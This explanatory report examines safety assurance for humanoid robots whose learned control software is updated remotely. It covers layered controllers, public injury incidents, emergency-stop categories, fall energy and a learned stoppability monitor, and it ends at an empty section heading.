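# Safety assurance for humanoid robots whose AI control software is updated remotely

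## What does it mean to assure the safety of a robot whose software keeps changing?

A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and usually a head, and is built to work in places designed for people. Some walk on two legs and others roll on a wheeled base. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that an outsider can check, that such a robot is acceptably safe for a stated use. For most of the history of industrial robots, engineers programmed an arm and bolted it to the floor behind a fence, and the program that passed inspection ran unchanged for years.

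Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, wrote for a study group of the engineers' association IEEE that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stands stably by itself, whereas a walking humanoid has to balance all the time. Humanoids also increasingly run on learned controllers, which are neural networks trained on demonstrations or by trial and error to turn sensor readings into movements. The maker can replace such a controller after the sale by remote update, which means sending new software, model weights or settings over a network to a robot already in service. The robot at work may then differ from the one an inspector tested.

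### From instruction to motor

The control software of a humanoid has layers that run at very different speeds. *Introducing Helix 02*, a launch post by the Californian maker Figure, describes three. The top layer takes in the camera scene and an instruction such as "carry the bowls to the counter", and puts the steps in order, but does not plan footsteps. It outputs numbers that encode the goal. The middle layer combines these with images from the head and palm cameras, touch readings from the fingertips and the positions of the joints to compute a target for every joint 200 times a second. Together the two layers form a vision-language-action model, a learned controller that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot actions.

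The whole-body controller is the fast layer underneath, which keeps the robot balanced while it carries out the movements. Figure's version is a network with 10 million parameters that runs 1,000 times a second. Figure trained it entirely in simulation, on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion.

The top layer is much slower. VIPS's catalogue entry *Figure Helix (Figure 02)* gives 7 to 9 cycles a second for the first Helix, released in February 2025. Figure's launch announcement, *Helix*, says the layers are split because large vision-language models are general but slow, while the networks that drive motion are fast but not general. The survey site *The 2026 Standard Stack* reports that other companies use much the same design, with typical rates of 7 to 10 cycles a second in the top layer, 100 in the middle and 1,000 at the bottom. A robot walking at one metre a second covers 11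 to 14 centimetres between two outputs of a planner at Helix's speed but only one millimetre between two outputs of the balance layer, so the balance layer alone has to handle a stumble.

Each joint also has a motor drive, whose electronics correct the motor current, commonly ten thousand times a second or more. The robot may also have safety hardware separate from this control stack, such as an emergency-stop circuit, a laser scanner that detects people, or a small certified controller that slows or stops the machine without using any neural network. In its post, Figure credits the balance network with making every motion smooth, safe and stable, and mentions no separate safety hardware. The post is a product announcement, so the omission proves little. Still, the balance network offers a different sort of protection from a separate circuit, because the maker can retrain it.

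### What a remote update can change

An update most obviously changes the model weights, the numbers inside the networks. It can also rewrite the planner's prompt, the standing text instructions for how a language-capable model should do its work. It can change calibration, the data that relate camera pixels and joint sensors to real positions; an error of one degree in a head camera misplaces an object two metres away by about 3.5 centimetres. It can replace the firmware in motor drives and sensors, and raise or lower the limits on speed, torque and grip force.

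The size of a software update does not show how large its effect will be. A speed limit, for example, is a single number, but doubling it from 0.5 to 1 metre per second quadruples the robot's kinetic energy at that limit. For a 66-kilogram robot carrying a 10-kilogram box, the energy rises from about 9.5 joules to 38.

A change to one layer of the software also affects the others. As Figure puts it, "Lift something and your balance changes; step forward and your reach changes." If the robot holds its 10-kilogram box 40 centimetres in front of its own centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forward by about 5 centimetres, and the whole-body controller has to lean the torso back to compensate. If an update then adds one line to the planner's prompt telling it to take two boxes per trip, the shift grows to about 9 centimetres, most of the way from mid-foot to toe. The robot is now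 closer to falling, even though its balance software has not changed. The extra lean also changes how far the arms reach and where the head cameras point.

With conventional code, an engineer can at least compare two versions line by line. In *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction*, Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis (2025) describe an older, hand-built type of whole-body controller that solves an optimisation problem many times a second. Balance, foot contact and motor limits come first, and tasks such as reaching can use only the freedom left over. A common variant gives every goal a weight and minimises a single sum, which allows smoother compromises but makes the result depend on the weights. For that variant, they recommend writing critical safety requirements as hard constraints rather than as weighted goals. With either kind of controller, a reviewer can find which priority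 or weight changed.

Figure's balance network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. Retraining it can change millions of parameters at once, and because individual parameters have no meaning a reviewer could identify, reviewers can't work out how the robot's behaviour will change by comparing two versions. They have to test the new version in trials. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, from Market Business News, summarises trials of a newer model, Helix 2.5, that Figure reported in September 2026. In 30 homes the robots had never seen, Helix 2.5 completed 56% of household tasks, such as making beds and folding towels, compared with 9% for a model trained the same way but without pretraining on Figure's dataset of human behaviour. The trials measured task completion, however, so a robot that knocked over a lamp while making a bed could still count as a success.

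Results from one place also don't reliably apply elsewhere. Researchers and executives told Reuters that a robot may do a task correctly at one workstation and fail when the object, lighting, angle or timing changes (Reuters investigation, in SigmaLive's *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job*).

### A box, a worker and the vocabulary of safety

A robot of average build, which Prather and Keller put at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms, is carrying a box down an aisle as a worker comes the other way. A hazard is anything that could cause harm. Here the hazards include the robot's moving mass, a box that could land on a foot, the gap between box and shelf where a hand could get caught, and the robot itself if it topples. Risk combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. A dropped box may be fairly likely and break a toe, while a 66-kilogram robot falling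 on someone crouching at a low shelf is less likely but far worse. An update that makes the robot walk faster raises the risk from nearly all of these hazards without adding a new one.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a University of Szeged review of 121 studies, describes three lines of defence against such risks. The robot can avoid contact by slowing down or changing its path, limit the force if contact happens anyway, and stop or fall in a controlled way when something breaks. Most of the studies concern physical safety. Software robustness and safety standards, which a remote update affects most directly, received comparatively little attention.

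A safety function is a part of the machine whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury. In the aisle, it consists of the scanner that detects the worker and the circuit that slows the robot. The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 sets five performance levels, a to e, for how reliably a safety function must work, defined by the chance of a dangerous failure per hour. At level a, that chance can be up to one in 10,000. It must be below one in a million at level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, and below one in ten million at level e.

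Nobody can establish figures like these by watching humanoids at work. Market Business News reports that BMW ran a Figure robot for about 1,250 hours at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025, which is one eight-hundredth of a million hours. Engineers instead calculate a performance level from the known failure rates of components, duplicated channels and self-tests. This works for relays and scanners, but a neural network has no comparable known failure rate, and any measured rate would apply only to the version tested. This is the main reason for keeping safety functions out of the learned controller.

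The last term is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the robot in the aisle, the claim might be that it can carry loads of up to 10 kilograms at up to half a metre a second among trained staff. The evidence would include the scanner's performance level, measured stopping distances, and a few thousand walks with boxes of different sizes. If the maker then retrains the balance network, the scanner's performance level still holds, but the stopping distances and walks were recorded with a gait the robot no longer has. Someone has to decide which evidence is still valid, and retraining a network doesn't produce a list of what changed.

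### How many there are, and where

An official of China's industry ministry said in October 2026 that the country had produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of the year and expected to pass 100,000 by the end of the year (Global Times, 2026). The head of a Chinese industry body gave the same number for shipments and called it 97% of the world total (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*).

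Market researchers count far fewer. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports just over 22,000 worldwide in the same six months, and the research firm IDC reports nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). Part of the gap comes from what is counted. In 2025, the Chinese maker Unitree built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. But those figures differ by less than a tenth, which is too little to explain a nearly twofold gap, and 廖 notes that the industry body did not disclose its method. The totals also include robots that can hardly fall over. Counterpoint's list of leading vendors includes Galbot, whose G1 has arms and a torso on four wheels.

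Few of these robots do the jobs that people imagine for them. Of the first-half shipments that Counterpoint counted, 33.6% went to entertainment and performance, 27% to research and the production of training data, 19% to service and guidance, 12.8% to manufacturing and 4.9% to warehousing, according to Xataka's *Imaginábamos a los robots humanoides trabajando en fábricas* (2026). Factories and warehouses together received roughly 3,900 robots. None of the five categories is for care or security. Service work led the growth in the third quarter, when Counterpoint's count for the year passed 38,000. In September, a theme park in Zhuhai, in southern China, began deploying more than 300 robots among visitors with no safety training.

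Industrial use remains small and slow. Carmakers run pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots" per plant, the International Federation of Robotics said in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). BMW added barriers and partitions for its pilot, so the pilot's 1,250 hours provide little evidence about a robot passing a worker in an aisle. At a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, 15 humanoids have handled over 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours, with a success rate above 98%, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. They take 35 to 40 seconds per part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. A 98% success rate would still allow about 1,200 failed attempts, most of them presumably harmless.

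### Who is steering

Some work that appears to be done by robots alone is done by people controlling them. At a state-funded training centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, trainers in headsets guide humanoids through sorting crates and packaging noodles to produce training data. A novice may need 300 attempts to produce one usable movement, SigmaLive reports, and one staff member estimated that the robots do simple tasks at a fifth of human speed.

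The Californian company 1X sells remote operation as a feature of NEO, a household humanoid priced at 20,000 dollars. Owners can book a 1X employee to guide the robot through chores it cannot yet do. According to smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the employee sees through the robot's head cameras and steers with a virtual-reality headset, the owner must approve each session, and lights on the robot's head change colour while the employee is connected. In one early press trial a person steered every movement, and the robot still nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X* reports that 1X's chief executive said in August 2026 that anyone who wants everything to work from the first day must accept some remote operation. When the model fails and an operator steps in, 1X uses the recording to train a later version.

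The share of humanoid robots' work that people steer is unknown, and the makers' videos are a poor guide to it. For *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), the small website Token Runner checked ten of these videos in October. Three, all from Figure, came with a statement that the robot was acting autonomously. Five gave no indication of whether it was.

The operator affects safety in two ways. First, steering from a distance adds delay. UA.News' *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian* (2026) reports that Unitree's newest full-body system takes 80 to 100 milliseconds to copy a movement, and that the company advises people to stay two to three metres away. At one metre a second, the robot with the box moves 8 to 10 centimetres during that delay. Second, the robot's safety record also reflects the operator's work. If a person takes over at every awkward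 corner, six months without an injury is evidence about the robot and the person together. An update that lets the model handle those corners alone starts a new record, even if the robot looks the same.

### Approving one version and selling the next

Tests, safety cases and any legally required approval apply to a particular combination of robot body, model weights, operating limits and type of workplace. But buyers are paying for a robot that is expected to change. 1X tells them that NEO "arrives with basic autonomy" and will grow in capability. Counterpoint Research expects makers to compete less on the performance of any one model and more on how quickly they can release the next.

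Freezing a robot's software would keep it consistent with its test report, but would also prevent improvements and safety fixes. The robots at the bearing factory could not hold parts steadily when they arrived. They needed about 15,000 rounds of grasping practice, then continual retraining on data from the production line, because laboratories don't fully reproduce conditions such as oil on the floor, people walking past and shifting light. The 98% is a result of this updating. A maker that discovers a dangerous fault will also want to correct it in every robot within days, and a rule that required the full set of tests for each correction would leave the faulty version running in the meantime. Without any such rule, however, robots could run software that their test reports don't cover.

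## How have humanoid robots harmed or endangered people so far?

Almost everything the public knows about humanoids hurting people comes from shows, rehearsals and test sessions, and much of it from phone videos. Two public databases, one run by the OECD, collect the cases from press coverage, and neither sends anyone to examine the robot. The OECD's summaries are AI-generated. Each entry is only as reliable as the article or clip behind it, and several of the articles contradict one another.

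Unitree made most of the robots involved. Its G1 is 127 centimetres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms, according to XJTLU's university equipment page *宇树G1教育机器人*. The G1's knee motor can deliver 90 newton-metres of torque. With a lower leg about 30 centimetres long, that produces about 300 newtons of force at the foot, roughly the weight of a 30-kilogram load, not counting the momentum of a swinging leg. The older H1 is as tall as an adult, at 180 centimetres, and weighs 47 kilograms.

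### Thrashing

In July 2025 an H1 humanoid hanging from a crane swung its arms and legs so violently that the whole apparatus crashed to the ground, narrowly missing the technicians beside it. Cix Liv of REK, a robot-combat company, posted the video. Liv later blamed human error, saying the team had run "a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground" (Ngo, 2025, *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*).

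That is a plausible cause. The balance layer pushes against the floor and uses the joint and tilt sensors to check whether the push worked. When the feet are in the air, pushing has no effect, so the error persists and the corrections probably grow. But the explanation comes only from the handler. Nobody had independently verified the clip, and Liv had asked viewers to make it go viral to help pay for repairs.

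Two months earlier, another H1, tethered by the head to a stand, flailed close to two people working on it. In *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?*, New Atlas guesses that either the tether made the robot's sensors register a fall or the handlers ran a program that misfired. Unitree had not replied to the outlet's questions. Fox News places Liv's robot in a Chinese factory, apparently mixing up the two cases.

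The evidence for an incident at a festival in Tianjin in February 2025 is weaker still. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) describes an H1 attacking a visitor who had held out a hand, and attributes this to "a programming or sensor error". New Atlas saw what appears to be the same clip but could not confirm that it was authentic.

### Planned movements with a person in reach

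A robot's dance or kung-fu routine is a stored sequence of movements. The balance controller adjusts these movements to keep the robot upright, but unless the robot also has a way to detect people, it carries on with the routine even if a child is standing in front of it.

The most serious publicly known injury happened on 12 November 2025, when a Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a kindergarten visit to a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. According to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026), a staff member was steering the robot by remote control, and the girl's family said it suddenly moved forward. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made an error with the controls.

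This is also one of the better documented cases, with a named place, medical details and a response from the people responsible. The accounts still differ on whether it was a show. 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026) reports that the family described a performance, while local officials told reporters that the robot was rehearsing for an exhibit that had not yet opened. The family repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications and training records and received neither, according to China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026)). The two sides settled in August 2026. Nobody has published a technical account of the software the robot was running.

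On 21 March 2026, at a public dance show in Shaanxi province, a robot's outstretched arm hit a boy in the face despite a cordon. NDTV's *Dancing Robot Slaps Child In Face At Public Show In China* (2026) describes handlers pulling the robot away while it continued its routine. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) attributes the injury partly to the robot's failure to detect the child. But no report shows that the routine used any detection. If it did not, the robot worked as designed and the cordon was too close.

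On 1 June 2026, a G1 humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach at an amusement park in Urumqi, in north-western China. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, describes the movements as a pre-programmed kung-fu display and cites the organisers' statement that the boy was not seriously hurt. His parents went to the police, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026). China Newsweek found no barrier at the site. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* is more cautious than most of the coverage, listing the model only as a likely G1 and the cause as not established.

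In December 2025, a Unitree G1 kicked a man in the groin while copying his shadow-boxing, which it followed through his motion-capture suit. The video appeared on the Chinese platform Bilibili on Christmas Day. Mugglehead's *Martial arts tech fail* attributes the kick to a lag between his movement and the robot's, but no one has published a measurement of the delay in this case. Even Unitree's newest copying system lags by up to a tenth of a second, in which a foot moving at 5 metres a second travels half a metre. The story spread largely because Elon Musk posted a laughing emoji. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* links some twenty articles, a few of them unrelated to the kick. Its classifier labelled most reports of the kick an "incident" and one a "hazard".

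The reports also conflict over the cause of an incident at a demonstration in Shaoxing, in eastern China, on 7 September 2026. Seconds after an engineer started a robot's program, the robot came towards him and kicked the remote control out of his hand, according to adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026). He was unhurt. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) says the developers blamed faulty control feedback or a miscalibrated motion sensor, but names no developer. Khaama Press reports that neither the developers nor the authorities had announced a cause. The robot finished with what looked like a martial-arts bow, which suggests a stored routine playing to its end. The engineer had to pick up the remote control before he could respond to the next kick.

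### Collisions and frights

On 3 February 2026 a robot and an elderly spectator collided in the lobby of a Chengdu shopping mall and both fell. According to 방's *'넘어지고 부딪히고' 中휴머노이드 로봇, 시연 무대서 '망신살'*, a Korean report based on Chinese press coverage, witnesses said the spectator was trying to avoid the approaching robot. China Newsweek reported that the robot, about 1.6 metres tall, suddenly left its planned route and moved towards the crowd, and that the spectator suffered soft-tissue bruising. The organisers had put up no barrier. Nobody has named the maker or explained why the robot left its route, if it did.

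The OECD's entry on the Chengdu incident, *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns*, also covers a robot from the carmaker XPeng that fell over on a stage in Shenzhen three days earlier and hurt no one. Counting entries would therefore give one event, although two robots malfunctioned.

The case with the firmest official confirmation involved no contact. Lusa's *Macau* (2026) reports that police in Macau confirmed in March 2026 that a woman in her seventies had gone to hospital after a humanoid robot frightened her in the street. An employee of a tutoring centre was operating the robot for advertising. Tests that measure only contact force would not detect this hazard.

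Basic facts about some viral clips are unknown. In a shop in Saratov, Russia, a robot kicked as it moved toward a customer who had pushed it. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* lists programming, contact sensors and a remote operator as possible explanations. Infobae describes another clip that supposedly shows a robot hitting several workers on its first day on the job. The robot's model is unknown, and the location is unconfirmed.

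### The stand-up kick

In February 2026 a Unitree G1 lost its balance while performing for a crowd in China. A man who seems to have been its operator tried to catch it, and as it hit the ground it thrashed its limbs and kicked him in the nose. The video later shows him squatting with his nose bleeding. Landymore's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* reports an explanation from Eren Chen, who shared the footage on 18 February and says he works for Booster Robotics, a rival maker. Chen wrote that Unitree's robot "is trained to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall", and called on Unitree to treat the matter as a high-priority safety issue.

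Training of this kind uses reinforcement learning, in which a simulated robot tries movements at random, receives a numerical reward at each time step, and gradually shifts towards the movements that earned more. In *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, He, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a G1 to get up this way. The first stage rewarded head height, gaining height, keeping the body upright, standing on both feet with growing force on them, and moving the left and right sides alike. The robot learned to get up in less than a second, with a motion they call fast but unsafe.

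The speed results from how training rewards the robot. Suppose a robot earns one point for every control step it spends upright, and each attempt lasts ten seconds at 50 steps a second. A robot that springs up in one second earns 450 points, and one that takes eight seconds earns 100. Unless the penalty for violent movement exceeds 350 points, training will favour the violent version. The simulation contains only the robot and a surface to lie on, so training never penalises hitting a person.

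Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, found the same tendency. With rewards alone, they write, the robot tends to learn "violent and jerky motions", hitting the ground hard and bouncing. Their remedy is a limit on each command. The controller sets a new target for every joint 50 times a second:

target = current position + β × a

Here *a* is the network's output, between −1 and 1, and β is a number that training gradually lowers. The motor pulls towards the target like a spring, so a smaller β reduces the torque and slows the limbs. Without the limit, the simulated robot still learned to stand up, but on flat ground its joints moved more than three times as much from one step to the next.

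He and colleagues instead took the path from the first stage, stretched it to eight seconds, and trained a second controller to follow it. Following the same path at one-eighth the speed divides each limb's kinetic energy by 64. On the real robot, the motion took about six seconds. *ROOF* (2026), a study of getting up under low ceilings, lists speed limits among the standard methods, so a maker that wanted its robot to stand up more gently would have known how to do it.

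However, these limits mainly protect the hardware. The "safety" scores in He and colleagues' paper measure how close the motors and joints come to their limits, because overloading damages them. Fall research also focuses on protecting the robot. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a protective fall for a G1-type robot, trained using measures such as the peak force between the robot's body and the ground. The learned movements included flinging out an arm and turning the waist by 180 degrees, which may protect the robot's head but injure someone trying to catch it.

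The two stand-up controllers also cannot detect that person, because they receive only joint angles, joint speeds, body tilt and rotation, and their own recent commands. A hand on the robot's shoulder registers only as an unexplained force, and the controllers are trained to overcome such forces, which is useful when the robot is alone on a hillside. Heise online's *HoST makes every humanoid robot stand up* describes a demonstration in which a man shoves a G1 running Huang and colleagues' controller to keep it down, and the robot stands up anyway.

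Chen's diagnosis therefore fits what researchers know about such training, but it rests on a video and comes from someone with a competitor's interest. Unitree has published no cause. The thrashing could also have come from the performance routine, or from the ordinary balance controller still running after the fall with the feet off the ground, much as in Liv's account of the crane. A similar doubt applies to a school show in May 2026, where a robot tripped and then began throwing kung-fu kicks near the other performers, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*. The footage can't show whether the robot was trying to get up, which would call for retraining, or finishing its act, which would call for a rule that ends the routine when the robot falls.

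### Has anyone traced an injury to a remote update?

No published account traces any of these events to a remote update. None gives the software version or the date of the last software change, and at least those facts would be needed to determine whether an update was involved.

The question is most open for the stand-up kick. When He and colleagues tested the G1 in early 2025, Unitree's own stand-up program was a hand-designed sequence, the same on left and right, that took nearly 11 seconds and worked only when the robot lay on its back on flat ground. If Chen is right that the robot of February 2026 ran a learned controller, someone had replaced that program on that robot by then. The G1 accepts remote updates, so Unitree could have sent the new controller to robots already sold. It could also have come installed on a newer unit, or the show's organisers could have loaded their own. China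 Newsweek reports that Chinese museums often buy Unitree robots and have them reprogrammed for exhibitions, so others besides Unitree change the software.

Liv's crane accident comes closest to having a confirmed software cause. The team ran a controller in a situation it had not been trained for, though the version was not faulty and may have worked well on the floor.

### What driverless forklifts have already taught

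Machines have hurt people by starting to move again after a stop. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, an article for the US occupational-safety institute NIOSH, describe the death of a 45-year-old warehouse worker in Washington State in 2015. A driverless forklift had stopped because its sensors detected an obstacle, probably a piece of plastic caught on the forks. Investigators believe he knelt under the raised forks to remove it, outside the sensors' field of view, without pressing the emergency stop. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed work and lowered its forks onto him.

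A fallen humanoid is dangerous in a similar way. It looks as if it has stopped, so people come close to help, and a recovery program may then start without a command. For a related machine, the remote-controlled demolition robot, the investigators advise staying out of reach until someone has put it in emergency stop or cut the power. One of these robots moved and pinned its operator to a wall after he bumped his remote control against it. The advice suits a fallen humanoid better than a standing one, which may fall when it loses power.

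Investigators also reconstructed the sequence of events in the forklift death and made recommendations to employers. No humanoid case has yet had such an investigation, and accounts of those cases come mostly from newspapers and social media.

### Why there is no injury rate

Nobody can calculate an injury rate for humanoid robots, because the number of injuries and the hours of exposure are both unknown. The Xiangyang case took more than nine months to reach the national press. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) is dated by the news coverage, so a count by entry date would put a 2025 injury in 2026. Injuries that nobody films may never become public. The record contains hardly any confirmed injuries from factories or warehouses, but few humanoids work there, and employers have little reason to publicise an accident.

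Operating hours are even harder to find. They have been published for a few factory pilots, but not by performers and rental companies, whose robots account for most of the known injuries. Even the number of robots at work is uncertain. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that "likely over 250" Unitree robots work in labour settings, a figure that excludes robots used for entertainment.

The cases above include four injuries at shows in the first half of 2026 (Chengdu, the stand-up kick, Shaanxi and Urumqi). If, hypothetically, 10,000 robots had each performed for one hour a week over those 26 weeks, the rate would be about 15 injuries per million hours of performance. At ten hours a week, it would be about 1.5. If the press reported only one injury in ten, the two rates would be about 150 and 15. The public record doesn't contain enough information to tell which of these figures is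 closest.

Injury trends are also hard to interpret. China Newsweek cites a forecast that China's robot rental market will grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026. With that much growth, reported injuries could increase severalfold even if each hour of performance became safer.

Schoonover and colleagues found the same gap for other new kinds of robot. US injury records have no standard code for robot-related cases and rarely describe how an accident happened, so investigators in Washington State search the records by keyword. A standard code would improve the count of injuries, but the hours would still have to come from the companies that make and operate the robots.

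## Why can a walking robot not simply be switched off?

A humanoid standing on its own feet needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting their power during a malfunction can make it fall. On most machines, the last protection is a red button that cuts the power. This works on a robot arm because brakes clamp the joints and the floor holds the base. Cutting the power would probably also have been the right response to the H1 that thrashed while hanging from a crane in 2025, since the crane was carrying its weight.

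### Three kinds of stop

Engineers sort stops into three categories, which the trade magazine Control Design explains using the US electrical standard NFPA 79. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately. A category 1 stop uses the motors to stop the machine, then removes power. A category 2 stop also stops the machine under control but leaves the power on.

According to a manual from the motor maker JVL that cites the European standard EN 60204-1, an emergency stop has to be category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment. A robot that responds to the red button by standing still with its motors running does not meet this requirement, because that is a category 2 stop.

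A Category 0 stop, which cuts power to the actuators immediately, can make a walking robot fall. Without brakes, its knees fold and it collapses. With brakes on every joint, it locks in its current pose and stays up only if its centre of mass is above its feet, which it often isn't in mid-step. In the stability chapter of *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, the 2025 report of the IEEE study group, Beiter, DeHart and colleagues write that engineers must assume a locked pose is unstable. A rigid robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up, tilted five degrees past its balance point, takes about 1.1 seconds to reach the floor, and less if it was already moving that way.

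### The energy of a fall

A fall releases the energy stored in the robot's height. For a 60-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, that is

E = m × g × h = 60 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.9 m ≈ 530 joules

This figure is an upper limit, because the centre of mass of a robot lying down is still perhaps 10 centimetres above the floor. Allowing for that reduces the figure to about 470 joules. The same robot walking at half a metre a second has 7.5 joules of kinetic energy. Speed limits, a common way to make robots safer near people, therefore barely reduce this hazard, since a robot standing still can release nearly as much energy by falling as one that is walking.

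The harm a falling robot does depends on where the person is. A rigid pole 163 centimetres tall, the average height of a humanoid robot, speeds up as it topples, and its top end is moving at about 7 metres a second when it hits the floor. The robot's head and shoulders are therefore moving fastest near the floor, where a crouching worker or a small child would be.

Lowering the robot before the power goes off reduces the energy of its fall. If a controlled crouch lowers the centre of mass from 0.9 metres to 0.5, the motors absorb about 235 joules and about 295 remain. A heavier robot releases more energy when it falls. Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid announced in September 2026, weighs 129 kilograms and is 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If its centre of mass is at half its height, a fall releases about 1,150 joules.

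Beiter and colleagues describe a zone around a robot that covers everywhere it could land if it fell. The zone is a circle with a radius equal to the robot's height, stretched in the direction of travel. They offer it as an example and do not recommend it as a rule. For a robot as tall as Digit 5, the zone would cover about 10 square metres before stretching.

The IEEE report also grades what a robot does after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. At level 0 it loses all power at once, and at level 1 it brakes. At level 2 it curls up to take up less space and cover its dangerous surfaces, regardless of its surroundings. At level 3 it first checks its surroundings and plans a way to a safe posture, and a variant of this level keeps enough energy in the joints to do so even after the main supply fails. At level 4 the robot always keeps a posture from which a collapse would not endanger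 anyone nearby, for example because it would fall away from them.

### How Digit stops

A robot arm that loses its safety signal can simply stop, but a walking robot can fall. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of its Digit robot had only a remote emergency stop. The Oregon company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell when communication between the two failed.

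Agility Robotics gave its humanoid robot Digit a category 1 stop, which keeps the power on until the robot can stop gently without falling over, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The stop also works if communication fails. The company put a safety controller inside the robot, separate from the main control system, to step in when that system has a software fault or makes a bad decision. In March 2025, Agility announced that the safety controller provides functions at performance level d.

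That grade applies to the part that sends the stop command. Digit also needs software to keep its balance while it slows down, and none of these descriptions gives a performance level for that software. Beiter and colleagues explain that one would be hard to calculate because a robot's balance depends on its posture, its load and the floor at that moment, and it can fall even when every component is working. They suggest measuring how often the behaviour succeeds, as carmakers do for automated driving, but found no standard test for it. A committee is drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial robots that balance actively, partly to fill this gap.

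Agility judged that Digit's category 1 stop was still not enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby, so it kept every deployed robot behind physical barriers. The company's 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites, reported in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), therefore provide little evidence about stopping next to a person. Agility was still ahead of much of the industry. At a trade fair in May 2025, its chief product officer, Melonee Wise, said that humanoid makers lacked even a basic red button that brings a robot to a stop, Tech Briefs (2025) reports.

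Agility designed Digit 5 to work without barriers. It uses cameras and other sensors to detect people, and a separate safety controller makes it move away, stop or sit down if someone comes too close. Sitting is the most useful response if the power has to be cut, because a seated robot has less far to fall and may be stable with its motors off. Agility's descriptions of the older Digit don't include a final posture. Customers will get early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, so there is no public record yet of how the sitting response performs in ordinary work.

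### Can the robot stop from here?

A category 1 stop depends on the robot being able to get from whatever it is doing to a safe posture, called the minimum-risk condition. A fixed program called the fallback controller takes over when something goes wrong and moves the robot into that posture. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, studied the states from which the fallback controller succeeds. They built a neural network called PRISM that estimates these states while the robot works.

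They define a value for every state x, where a state includes the robot's posture and motion:

V_stop(x) = the probability that a stop begun in state x reaches the minimum-risk condition within a time limit, with no fall, forbidden collision or joint-limit violation on the way

In the trial, the minimum-risk condition was standing upright on both feet with the arms at the sides. A state x counts as stoppable if V_stop(x), the estimated probability that a stop begun in that state will succeed, is at least a threshold α (alpha). If 90 of 100 stops begun in the same state would succeed, V_stop is 0.9, so the state is stoppable with α at 0.8 but not at 0.95. When the estimate falls below α, the monitor can start the fallback controller before the robot gets into a state from which it can no longer stop.

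Nobody can calculate V_stop exactly for a robot with 29 joints, and testing it on hardware would mean many falls. So the researchers recorded the states the robot passed through during its task and loaded them into a simulator. From each state, they triggered the fallback controller and labeled the state 1 if the simulated robot reached the final posture and 0 if it fell or hit something. They then trained the network to predict these yes-or-no labels, from which it learns a probability. If nine out of ten very similar states are labeled 1, its error is smallest when it outputs 0.9.

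Most states in ordinary work are easy to stop from and teach the network little, so PRISM started with three recorded runs of the task and added three more in each round. After each round, the researchers identified the kinds of states where the network's errors were largest and sampled those more densely in time than the rest. After 17 rounds they had labelled 7,339 states from 54 runs. The resulting monitor recognised 87.9% of the unstoppable states, compared with 78.3% for one trained on a similar number of evenly spaced samples. Sampling all 54 runs evenly did slightly better, at 89.2%, but needed 12,564 labels. PRISM saves simulation time but does not make the monitor more accurate than plentiful data would.

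### How often the monitor is wrong

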